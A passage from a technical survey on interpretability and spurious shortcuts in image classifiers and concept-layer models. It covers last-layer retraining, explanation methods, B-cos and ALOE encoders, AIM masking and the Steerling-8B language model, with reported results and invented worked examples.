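| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (relations between sentences) | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell by a few points on the image datasets, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds. Only the last layer changed, so the features must already have contained the information needed for these better predictions. The backbone had kept bird and background separate enough for a linear layer to use the bird and largely ignore the background, as in the version of the marker example that outputs the marker and the opacity as two numbers.

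Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds even though it could have classified the training images by background alone.

CBDebug's version for bottlenecks is closely related, since it also retrains only the final layer. The main difference is how it finds the groups. Kirichenko and colleagues needed a background label for each image in the balanced set, while CBDebug estimates the background from the scores for concepts that someone has rejected. The most practical advantage of a concept layer here is that a few judgments about concept names can replace thousands of image labels.

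Later work confirms that retraining depends heavily on those labels. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that retraining helps even on data as unbalanced as the original training set. They found that it did not improve on ordinary training when the group balance was really the same. Methods that seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images the first model got wrong.

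A new last layer also can't recover what the backbone fails to represent well. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the network learned too little about the vehicles for a new layer to separate them reliably. They also tested images whose shape and texture suggest different objects. A network trained on ImageNet followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only its last layer on images without useful texture raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them gave 81.4%.

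Results are less encouraging on medical data than on the benchmarks. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that the method can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves models susceptible to shortcuts. *BiasFlow* (2026) adds that the backbone may still encode the shortcut even when the head is robust. Training another head on the same features could then bring the problem back, unless the backbone is also repaired.

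### Whether explanations reveal unsuspected shortcuts

All these repairs start after someone has identified the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people identify shortcuts. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to images of other classes made it predict the class that had carried it in training more than 85% of the time.

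When the researchers examined images that contained the tag, the heatmaps highlighted it. But the heatmaps often highlighted the tag for normal models too, which did not rely on it, so they also produced false alarms. For images without the tag, the heatmaps gave no clear sign of a problem. The blurred background was hard to detect in every case.

TCAV, another method in the study, measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to a concept the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts. When they supplied only medical concepts, the results for faulty and normal models were too similar to tell apart.

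The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model. The table gives median ratings for the faulty model.

| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
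| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful of the model, but only those given both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 reply, argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all. Adebayo and colleagues did not test concept bottlenecks, but their TCAV result is relevant because both methods depend on having the right concept in the list.

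### Searching for shortcuts without labels

Several 2026 methods search trained vision models for shortcuts that nobody has specified in advance. Mertia and colleagues start from pairs of training images that belong to different classes but have very similar vectors. They reason that something other than the class must make the images in each pair alike, and that it is probably a shortcut.

They tested this with frozen CLIP features on UrbanCars, a dataset of two types of car with two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. Across all cross-class pairs, 18.1% shared a shortcut, but 94.8% of the most similar of those pairs did. Their method then learns a linear transformation that moves these similar pairs apart and pulls together dissimilar images of the same class. With a linear classifier on top, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.7% to 81.2%, and overall accuracy from 81.2% to 90.6%.

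Apart from any rescaling of the vectors, the two linear steps amount to one linear classifier, as in a linear concept bottleneck. CLIP's features must therefore have already contained the information needed for a much better head. This extends Kirichenko and colleagues' finding to a backbone not trained on the task.

Knowing the names of the shortcuts was less useful. PRISM, an earlier method, removes the directions in CLIP's feature space that correspond to a text description of the shortcut. When a language model guessed the shortcuts, worst-group accuracy with a linear classifier fell to 3.2%. Giving PRISM the correct descriptions raised it to 17.7%, still less than half the unrepaired probe's accuracy. The directions for the two shortcuts overlapped considerably (cosine similarity 0.58), and Mertia and colleagues think that removing one left part of the other behind. Removal may also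 have damaged features that the classifier needed.

Mertia and colleagues' method repairs a model but does not produce a readable description of the shortcut. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, try to provide one. They split a network's internal activations for each predicted class into about ten concepts, which users see as image patches. For images the model got wrong, they then calculate a small change to the activations that would push the prediction towards the right answer. They treat a concept as suspicious if this change tends to switch it on in images of a class that the model missed and off in images wrongly assigned to that class.

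Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a "sea" concept is active in 10% of missed waterbirds before the change and 80% after it. Among landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, it goes from 90% to 30%. The score is the average of the two shifts:

(0.70 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.65

Vitry and colleagues treat any concept above 0.55 as a likely shortcut. On Waterbirds, the patches that most activated such concepts consisted, on average, of more than 80% background. Suppressing these concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. (Researchers remove features from language models in a similar way.)

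The results on CelebA were weaker. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but random suppression produced 45.4% with a very large spread. The suspicious concepts correlated only weakly with gender (0.16 on average) and seemed to reflect hair length and shape. Those features could be a real shortcut that the dataset's labels don't capture, but it is hard to judge such a method when nobody knows all the shortcuts.

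Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for concepts that strongly influence a class but rarely appear with it in a broad collection of images. Their examples, including graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, are persuasive, but they report no figure for how often the method finds a real shortcut. They also raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%, but they did this by comparing training images that had land backgrounds with ones that had water backgrounds, which requires knowing that the background is the problem.

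Other audits require this knowledge from the start. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that maps where different shortcuts appear in images, but users must first name an attribute to investigate and train a separate model to recognise it.

### Concept bottlenecks as decision support

Useful information in a concept layer helps only if people notice it and act on it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 705 participants. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and the other sorted photographs into two species of sparrow. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and was right about 80% of the items that participants saw. Some participants could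 change the concept values and see how the prediction changed. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

Participants did better with concepts than with no support, but the overall difference between showing concepts and showing only the label was not statistically significant in either task. The benefit was clearer when the email model was wrong. In those cases, participants who saw its concepts answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

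In the sparrow task, participants changed 33% of the concept values that were wrong and 5% of those that were right. Their accuracy was 88% on photographs where they made a change and 79% on the others. The email task showed no such benefit, perhaps because it is harder to agree on whether an email has an "operational tone" than on whether a bird has a striped chest.

About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Among the rest, accuracy in the sparrow task was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the label. The difference may be because the people who made changes were more motivated. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, can easily recognise the concepts and use the controls.

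The sparrow task also favoured the model, because the researchers chose photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand. Participants could correct a missed chest stripe because it had its own box on the screen. People can reject a shortcut only if it is also shown to them. Enouen and Galhotra's students could reject "beach" because the researchers had deliberately included likely shortcuts in the concept list. If the list had contained only parts of birds, background information might still have leaked into the scores for wings and beaks, and the students would have had no background concept to delete.

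Someone would then have to find the shortcut another way, which usually requires images in which it fails. Mertia and colleagues' most revealing pairs contain such an image, and Vitry and colleagues' method starts from the model's mistakes. CBDebug also depends on such images, since it can give more weight to waterbirds on land only if the dataset contains some. If every X-ray of a diseased lung had a metal marker and no X-ray of a healthy lung did, none of the three methods would work until someone collected X-rays that broke this pattern.

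## Image encoders trained to be interpretable

The heads and repairs described so far mostly leave the encoder's computation unreadable. A person can compare a concept's score with its name but can't follow how the encoder got that score from the image. Some researchers have tried to make this step understandable by restricting the encoder. They change the arithmetic of its layers, limit how much of the image each feature can cover, or block parts of the image from reaching the classifier.

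### B-cos layers

An ordinary neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The sum depends on the lengths of the input vector x and the weight vector w, and on the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced this sum with

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

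where ŵ is the weight vector rescaled to length 1 and B is usually 2. The output can never exceed the length of x, and it reaches that limit only when the weights and the input are perfectly aligned.

For a given image, the cosine is just a number, so it can be treated as part of the weights. Each layer then multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on the image, and the matrices of all the layers multiply into one:

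output = W_L … W₂ W₁ x = W(x) x

A pixel's contribution to a class is its value times its weight in that class's row of W(x). The contributions add up exactly to the class score, provided that no layer adds a constant. B-cos networks therefore omit these constants, called biases. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in some networks with biases, the biases accounted for most of the gap between the top two classes, which a map of pixel contributions would not have shown.

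Here is an invented example of a neuron with two pixels as input, weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and B = 2.

| Pixels | Cosine | Weights after scaling | Contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1.0 | 0.60 and 0.80 | 1.80 + 3.20 | 5.00 |
| 3 and 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 and 0.48 | 1.08 + 0 | 1.08 |

In the first row, the second pixel contributes 3.20, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 3.92 because the change also reduces the weight on the first pixel. The contributions are exact for the original image but don't reliably predict the effect of editing it. With a linear head, the contributions exactly predict the effect of editing its scores.

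### What W(x) leaves unexplained

An additive model uses the same curves for every patient, while a B-cos network computes a new W(x) for every image. Each weight depends on all the pixels that influenced the network's cosines, and the contribution map does not show why the weights have the values they do.

B-cos maps are easier to read because of how training shapes the weights, not because their sums are exact. An ordinary ReLU network without biases also equals W(x)x, but its maps are usually hard to interpret. A B-cos neuron can produce a large output only if its weights line up with its input, so training for high scores on the correct class pushes the weights towards patterns that recur in images of that class. The resulting maps often resemble the object. But if a metal letter recurs in X-rays of diseased lungs, training would push the weights towards the letter as well.

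Böhle and colleagues found an unintended pattern of this kind in some of their networks, which used the edges of the image to raise the scores of all classes and then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong ones. The maps correctly highlighted the edges, which confused anyone who expected to see the object. Changing the training targets fixed the problem.

Vision transformers fit into the same framework, except that their pixel contributions alone don't add up to the whole score. An attention layer takes a weighted average of its inputs, so for a given image it is also a matrix. But transformers add a learned vector to each patch to mark its position, and part of the score comes from these vectors.

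### Converting pretrained encoders

B-cos networks trained from scratch can be nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, but the loss in accuracy varies between architectures. In Böhle and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the B-cos version of ResNet-50 lost 0.2 points, while that of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent network, lost 5.0. Among standard vision transformers, the smallest lost 10.3 points and the largest lost 0.7.

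Few organisations can afford to train a modern encoder from scratch. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed converting existing networks. The method replaces standard layers with B-cos layers, removes the biases and trains the network a little further on its original task. It works less well for transformers, the architecture of most current encoders.

Maser, Gairola and colleagues (2026) address this in *Align Once to Explain*, which introduces a method called ALOE. They make a B-cos copy of a pretrained transformer and show the original, called the teacher, and the copy, called the student, the same unlabelled images. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's vectors by minimising

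1 − cos(student's vector, teacher's vector)

for the final image vector and for the patch vectors at three depths in the network. The main version used about 15 million images.

The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on the frozen encoders. DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, and SigLIP2 is a Google encoder trained on images and captions. The last two columns are averages over ten datasets, including ImageNet.

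| Encoder | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, B-cosification | ImageNet, ALOE | Ten datasets, original | Ten datasets, ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Base | 81.2% | 77.7% | 81.1% | 79.6% | 80.4% |
| SigLIP2, Base | 84.2% | 75.1% | 83.8% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| SigLIP2, Large | 87.2% | – | 87.1% | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| DINOv3, Small | 78.6% | – | 77.7% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| DINOv3, Base | 84.4% | 73.6% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 90.0% |
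| DINOv3, Large | 86.9% | – | 86.6% | 91.7% | 91.4% |

ALOE lowers ImageNet scores by less than half a point for every encoder here except the smallest. The loss is larger on tasks that need precise positions. When Maser and colleagues tested matching points between two views of the same indoor scene, the original DINOv3 matched 35.9% of them to within five pixels and the student matched 26.5%. A newer version, ALOEv2, does substantially better on this kind of task, according to rmaser's model page *ALOE*.

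To test the maps, Maser and colleagues arranged four photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive evidence for each class fell on the photograph of that class. A map that spread the evidence evenly would score 25%. The DINOv3 student scored 82.7%, compared with 62.0% for the best post-hoc heatmap of its teacher. This is good evidence that the maps are specific to a class. But a map that highlighted only the logo on a garbage truck would still score 100%, because the logo is in the same photograph as the truck.

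### Whether the student inherits the teacher's shortcuts

The student is trained to reproduce its teacher's output, much as DisParQ is trained to reproduce its backbone's, so there is strong reason to expect it to inherit the teacher's failures. If the student reached a loss of zero, its vector for every image would point in the same direction as the teacher's. If the vectors were then rescaled to the same length, the same linear head would make the same predictions on either encoder, including the same mistakes.

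Real students don't reach zero loss, but they come close enough to replace their teachers in some uses. Maser and colleagues replaced SigLIP2's image encoder with the student and kept the original text encoder, which had never been trained with the student. Accuracy on ImageNet, using only the class names, fell from 78.1% to 77.2%. A student this similar to its teacher has probably kept most of the teacher's sensitivity to things like printed text. It could differ more on images unlike those used for alignment, such as X-rays, where it might lose old shortcuts or gain new ones.

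Maser and colleagues did not test whether the student inherits the teacher's hidden failures. They evaluated ALOE on standard classification datasets and on tasks such as estimating depth, none of which breaks the link between a shortcut and a label. Some of their maps spread into the background, for classes such as holsters and bulletproof vests, and they suggest that these maps could reveal shortcuts in the model. Changing the backgrounds would test this. A more direct test of inheritance would train the same linear head on teacher and student, using Kauffmann and colleagues' truck images, and compare how much accuracy each loses when every truck has a logo.

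A student that inherits a shortcut may still be easier to audit than its teacher. If the metal letter raised the score for lung disease, the student's map would show positive evidence there. A shortcut that covers the same area as the real evidence would be much harder to see. The compression marks in Hoffmann and colleagues' bird photographs covered the birds too, and a hospital's stain colours the tissue that pathologists examine. The student's map also describes only the student, so using it to explain the teacher would again be a post-hoc explanation.

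### Dual-IFM and patches of the retina

Another way to make a map trustworthy is to limit what each feature can see. Mensah, Roa and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Towards Interpretable Foundation Models for Retinal Fundus Images*. Their model, Dual-IFM, examines photographs of the back of the eye. Its architecture, BagNet-33, computes each feature from a square of only 33 × 33 pixels. A linear layer turns the features at each location into evidence for each disease, and the score is the average:

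score for a disease = average of its evidence over all locations

DINO-QPM also averages maps, but its patch vectors contain information from the whole image. In Dual-IFM, evidence at one location can't come from the other side of the retina. The features the network detects inside each square are still opaque.

Mensah and colleagues pretrained Dual-IFM without labels on about 800,000 retinal photographs from three collections. They compared it with RETFound, the most widely used foundation model for such images, on seven datasets not used to pretrain Dual-IFM. The table gives the AUCs. For the last two columns, they fine-tuned the whole network.

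| Dataset | Dual-IFM, linear probe | RETFound, linear probe | Dual-IFM, fine-tuned | RETFound, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS (diabetic eye disease) | 0.926 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.940 |
| DeepDRiD (diabetic eye disease) | 0.856 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| IDRiD (diabetic eye disease) | 0.718 | 0.668 | 0.799 | 0.764 |
| Messidor-2 (diabetic eye disease) | 0.868 | 0.797 | 0.862 | 0.845 |
| Glaucoma Fundus | 0.897 | 0.913 | 0.924 | 0.947 |
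| PAPILA (glaucoma) | 0.729 | 0.577 | 0.648 | 0.689 |
| FIVES (several diseases) | 0.928 | 0.837 | 0.881 | 0.936 |

Dual-IFM outperformed RETFound on five of the seven datasets with a linear probe and on three after fine-tuning. This is impressive because Dual-IFM has 18 million parameters and RETFound has 303 million. However, the comparison doesn't show how much the small squares reduce accuracy, because the two models also differ in their training methods and data. The most similar model in the study, a BagNet trained with a more standard method, can't isolate this effect either because it is also restricted to small squares.

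The evidence maps agreed fairly well with doctors' annotations. When the model was fine-tuned with a penalty that kept the maps sparse, 67% of the ten strongest patches in IDRiD images fell on marked lesions, compared with 38% for heatmaps of RETFound. Some of that difference may come from the heatmap method rather than the models.

Dual-IFM gets its name from having a second kind of interpretability. A separate branch of the network places every image on a two-dimensional chart, where eyes with similar disease severity tend to lie close together. The classifier does not use this chart, so the chart can't explain a prediction. It could still help detect shortcuts if someone coloured the points by clinic or camera and found that they formed clusters, but Mensah and colleagues coloured them by disease grade.

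None of these results measures vulnerability to shortcuts. The seven datasets were new to the encoder, but Mensah and colleagues trained a new head on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, so no head was tested under distribution shift.

### Masking the background during training

Of the encoder designs covered here, AIM has the most direct evidence on shortcuts. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) starts with a network pretrained on ImageNet and adds small modules at several depths. Each module chooses which locations to keep by multiplying the features at every location by 1 or 0. The network then combines the remaining features to predict the class. Training uses only the image labels and a penalty that gradually reduces the share of locations kept from 100% to a target such as 25%.

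The table gives results for ConvNeXt-Tiny on two datasets with misleading backgrounds. In the harder version of Waterbirds, the background matches the type of bird in every training image. The Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracy.

| Model | Waterbirds, 95% matched | Waterbirds, 100% matched | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AIM | 81.6% | 39.6% | 59.5% |
| AIM, 25% open | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77.4% |
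| AIM, 35% open | 92.3% | 78.1% | 71.0% |

These are large gains, and on ImageNet100 AIM was slightly more accurate than the original network. The middle column is especially notable because its training set has no images that break the pattern, and CBDebug and the searches for unlabelled shortcuts all need some.

Alshami and colleagues' explanation is that a network forced to select a few locations will select the features that generalise best. That can't fully explain the results on the harder version of Waterbirds, where bird and background predict the training labels equally well, so the labels don't favour the bird. The network's preference for the bird must come from something else, such as the features learned in pretraining or the kind of region that is easiest to isolate with a mask. AIM might therefore be much less effective against a compact shortcut, such as a metal letter on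 a chest X-ray. The letter could fit into a single open location, and a mask could keep it and discard the lungs.

The best mask size also differs between datasets. An open share of 25% was six points better than 35% on TravelingBirds but four points worse on the harder Waterbirds. On ImageNet100 the two were almost equally accurate, so ordinary test data would help little in choosing between them.

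The masks are part of the computation, and the classifier receives nothing from a closed location. However, the features at an open location can already contain information from the surrounding background, and the modules that choose the locations also see the background. Alshami and colleagues' description of the result as "what you see causes what you get" is therefore only partly true.

The heatmaps did not always reflect the gains in accuracy. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of each model's heatmap fell on the bird. For a version of AIM that also used an earlier layer, with 35% of locations open, worst-group accuracy on the harder Waterbirds rose from 39.6% to 77.1% while the heatmap score stayed at 57.2%. On the easier Waterbirds, accuracy rose by nine points and the heatmap score fell by five. Most other versions of AIM improved on both measures.

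### The head changes the map

Even with a fixed encoder, the map depends on how the head is trained. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How to Probe* by training pairs of linear heads on the same frozen encoders. They trained one head in each pair with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which compares the classes with one another, and the other with binary cross-entropy, which scores each class separately.

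They scored the maps with a grid of photographs, as Maser and colleagues later did. The choice of loss affected the scores more than the pretraining method did. LRP heatmaps for the original DINO encoder scored 52% with the first loss and 92% with the second. B-cos maps for a B-cos encoder trained with the DINO method scored 43% and 80%.

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes all the scores for an image by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, an image has a bird feature of 1 and a background feature of 3.

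| | Weights for species A (bird, background) | Weights for species B (bird, background) | Scores for A and B | Contributions to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 2 and 1 | Bird 2, background 0 |
| Head 2 | 2, 5 | 1, 5 | 17 and 16 | Bird 2, background 15 |

Both heads give species A a probability of 73%, and their outputs would match on every other image too. But the second head's explanation is mostly background. Gairola and colleagues built a real pair of equivalent heads whose maps scored 65.7% and 11.9%.

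Both explanations in the example are arithmetically correct, but each explains a single class score, while the prediction depends on the difference between scores. Subtracting B's contributions from A's gives 1 for the bird and 0 for the background with either head. An auditor looking for shortcuts should therefore ask why the model preferred one class to another. This also applies to concept bottlenecks that use cross-entropy, since their final layers are linear too.

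### Compared with a readable head alone

The main gain in faithfulness is that an exact explanation can start at the pixels or at small patches of the image. A readable encoder could also be combined with a readable head, because W(x) can explain any number a B-cos network computes, including a concept score from a linear layer on top. In the marker example, a map of the "opacity" score would highlight the metal letter, giving the radiologist a reason to distrust the concept's name. A map of the final diagnosis might do the same, but it would not show which concept was at fault.

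Image encoders can be made interpretable with very little loss of accuracy. ALOE lost less than half a point on larger encoders, while concept bottlenecks lost 3 to 19 points when each prediction depended on about five concepts. But ALOE offers a much weaker form of interpretability, because its maps show users where the evidence is and users have to work out what it means.

How much an interpretable design reduces exposure to shortcuts depends on whether it changes which features the model uses. AIM's masks change them, and its accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds improved greatly. ALOE trains its student to keep the teacher's features, so it protects against a shortcut only if a person sees the shortcut on a map and acts on it.

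## Steerling-8B, a language model trained with a concept layer

Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, explains its output with concepts instead of maps. It divides the score of every word it could write among these concepts, many of which have names. The company Guide Labs trained the model and its concept layer together from the start. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presented it in February as the first inherently interpretable language model, and Madsen and colleagues published a technical report in June. But the concept layer comes after the whole transformer, so it can explain only the last step of the computation.

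### From the transformer to an output score

Most language models write one token at a time. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which starts from a block of blank positions and can fill in several at once. For each position, 32 transformer layers produce a vector h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would pass h straight to the output head, a linear layer that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

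1. A small network gives each of 33,732 labelled concepts, such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine, an activation between 0 and 1. Every concept has its own vector. The layer multiplies each vector by its activation and adds up the results to get k̂.
2. A second small network does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels in the training data. Their sum is û.
3. The residual ε is whatever remains, h − k̂ − û.

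Because the output head is linear, the score for a token is

score = Σ kᵢ (Kᵢ · w) + Σ uⱼ (Uⱼ · w) + ε · w

where kᵢ and uⱼ are the activations, Kᵢ and Uⱼ are the concepts' vectors, and w is the token's weight vector in the output head. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts contribute at each position.

Here is an invented example with two-number vectors. The token is "lease", and its weights are (1, 2).

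| Part of h | Vector | Contribution to "lease" |
|---|---|---|
| "Tenant law" (labelled) | 0.8 × (2, 1) = (1.6, 0.8) | 3.2 |
| A discovered concept | 0.5 × (1, −1) = (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.4) | 1.0 |
| Total | (2.3, 0.7) | 3.7 |

If someone sets the activation of "tenant law" to 0 and leaves the residual alone, the score falls by exactly 3.2, to 0.5.

The total, (2.3, 0.7), is exactly the vector that the transformer produced. The two always match because the residual makes up any difference. If the activation of "tenant law" had been 0.1, its contribution would have been 0.4 and the residual's 3.8, and the score would still have been 3.7. In ordinary use, the concept layer therefore divides up the score without changing it. The concepts affect the output only when someone edits them or during training, when the developers randomly drop the residual so that the model learns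 to rely on concepts.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design without the residual, which passed only k̂ and û to the output head. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual after comparing the two designs in a smaller model. Without it, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual and 25% for guessing.

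### Labels and losses

The concept names come from other language models. A Mistral model tagged 44 million short passages. Guide Labs grouped about 14 million distinct tags into roughly 33,600 topics and added 126 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and alignment. A smaller model then labelled the 11 billion passages in the training data.

These labels are noisy. A language model rated how strongly the assigned concepts were present in held-out passages, and the average was 2.94 on a scale where 2 means weakly present and 3 means moderately present. The concept names did well in a small test with people, which covered 34 concepts. Participants saw words typical of the passages that carry a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5. Guide Labs' names averaged 3.98, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. But the test checked whether names fit groups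 of passages, not what Steerling's activations respond to.

Training combines four losses:

- The language-modelling loss rewards the model for restoring tokens that the developers have replaced with blanks.
- The concept loss compares the activations with the labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to match what the correct labelled concepts leave out of h.
- The independence loss penalises linear correlation between k̂ and û, so that the discovered concepts don't simply repeat the labelled ones.

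Only the first two change the transformer. The other two update just the network for discovered concepts.

A label applies to a whole passage and doesn't show which words express the concept. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − k at token 1) × (1 − k at token 2) × …

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. A single high activation satisfies the loss, even if it falls on an irrelevant word.

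For much of training, Guide Labs also replaced some predicted activations with the correct labels before they reached the output head. Otherwise the language-modelling loss could push extra information into the activations, a problem called leakage.

### Five conditions and the case against post-hoc methods

Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability by five conditions. They call the first three causal faithfulness and the last two semantic faithfulness.

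| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an edit before anyone runs the edited model |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for edits of this kind |
| Interpretation | Each name accurately describes what its variable encodes |
| Coverage | The named variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest |

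They argue that post-hoc methods can't guarantee these conditions, because nothing in ordinary training makes the explanations valid. A linear probe can find information that the network never uses. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, while people usually want to know what would happen if a word were missing. Deleting the word may give the model an input unlike any it was trained on. A written chain of reasoning can reach the right answer by steps that had no part in the computation.

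Equally accurate models can have faithful explanations that conflict, as the asthma and inhaler terms did. Madsen and colleagues respond by setting the list of concepts before training, so every model has the same vocabulary, though two models could still use it differently.

This is a strong case against trusting post-hoc explanations without tests, but parts of it also apply to Steerling. The residual makes the first two conditions easy to meet formally. Someone could insert a sparse autoencoder before the output head of an ordinary model, add back whatever it failed to reconstruct, and get an equally exact division of the score. Steerling differs in its training, which names the labelled concepts in advance and pushes the model to rely less on the residual. Evidence for those differences has to come from the last two conditions.

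Steerling's explanations of which input words mattered also depend on gradients. They use integrated gradients, a method that moves each word's vector in small steps from a blank to its real value and adds up the gradients along the way. Steerling was trained on blanks as well as real words, which is an advantage over most language models, but it was not trained on the mixtures in between.

A third kind of explanation retrieves training passages that resemble the output. Guide Labs' February announcement described these as the training data that drove the output. The technical report claims only that they are similar to it. The method measures this similarity indirectly, by converting Steerling's vectors into those of a different model.

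### The cost in size, loss and accuracy

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Its share was 89% in the smallest test models, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1% in the largest language models if the number of concepts stays the same.

Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept layer to measure its effect on learning, and describes the penalty as a small, fixed offset that does not grow with scale. The ordinary models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations for training and the concept models used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰, so the two can be compared directly over only a tenfold range. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², but Guide Labs did not train an ordinary model of the same size for comparison.

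"Fixed" is also only approximate. For the diffusion models, loss scaled as compute to the power −0.053 without the concept layer and −0.072 with it. If both trends continued, the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the smallest concept models, which have few parameters left for anything but concepts.

The best fit to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and its actual loss was 2.72. The difference of 0.11 means that Steerling gave the correct tokens about 10% less probability than predicted, on a geometric average. The forecast was fairly accurate, given that Steerling was trained with about 250 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit.

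The table compares averages over seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. All the other models date from between 2023 and early 2025.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 |
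| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |

Madsen and colleagues summarise this as performance within about 10% of the other models. That is roughly right for the average of all six, 57.8, but some of the individual differences are large. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, used about twice as much compute and scored 10 points higher, which contradicts Guide Labs' statement that Steerling was ahead of models with comparable budgets. The comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can be reasonably capable, but it can't show how much the layer reduces accuracy, because the models also differ in their training data and methods.

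### The share that passes through labelled concepts

For coverage, Madsen and colleagues use the following measure:

concept contribution = (|k̂ · w| + |û · w|) / (|k̂ · w| + |û · w| + |ε · w|)

In the "lease" example, this is (3.2 + 0.5) / 4.7, or 79%. Steerling's average is 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual.

The figure combines the labelled and discovered concepts, and the technical report doesn't give a separate share for the labelled ones. If the discovered concept had contributed 3.2 to "lease" and "tenant law" had contributed −0.5, the result would still be 79%. The combined share is therefore weak evidence of how much of a prediction the concepts named in advance can explain.

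Using absolute values can also make the concepts' share too high. Suppose the labelled concepts contribute +10, the discovered concepts −10 and the residual 2. The concepts cancel out, so the whole score comes from the residual, but the measure puts the concepts' share at 20/22, or 91%.

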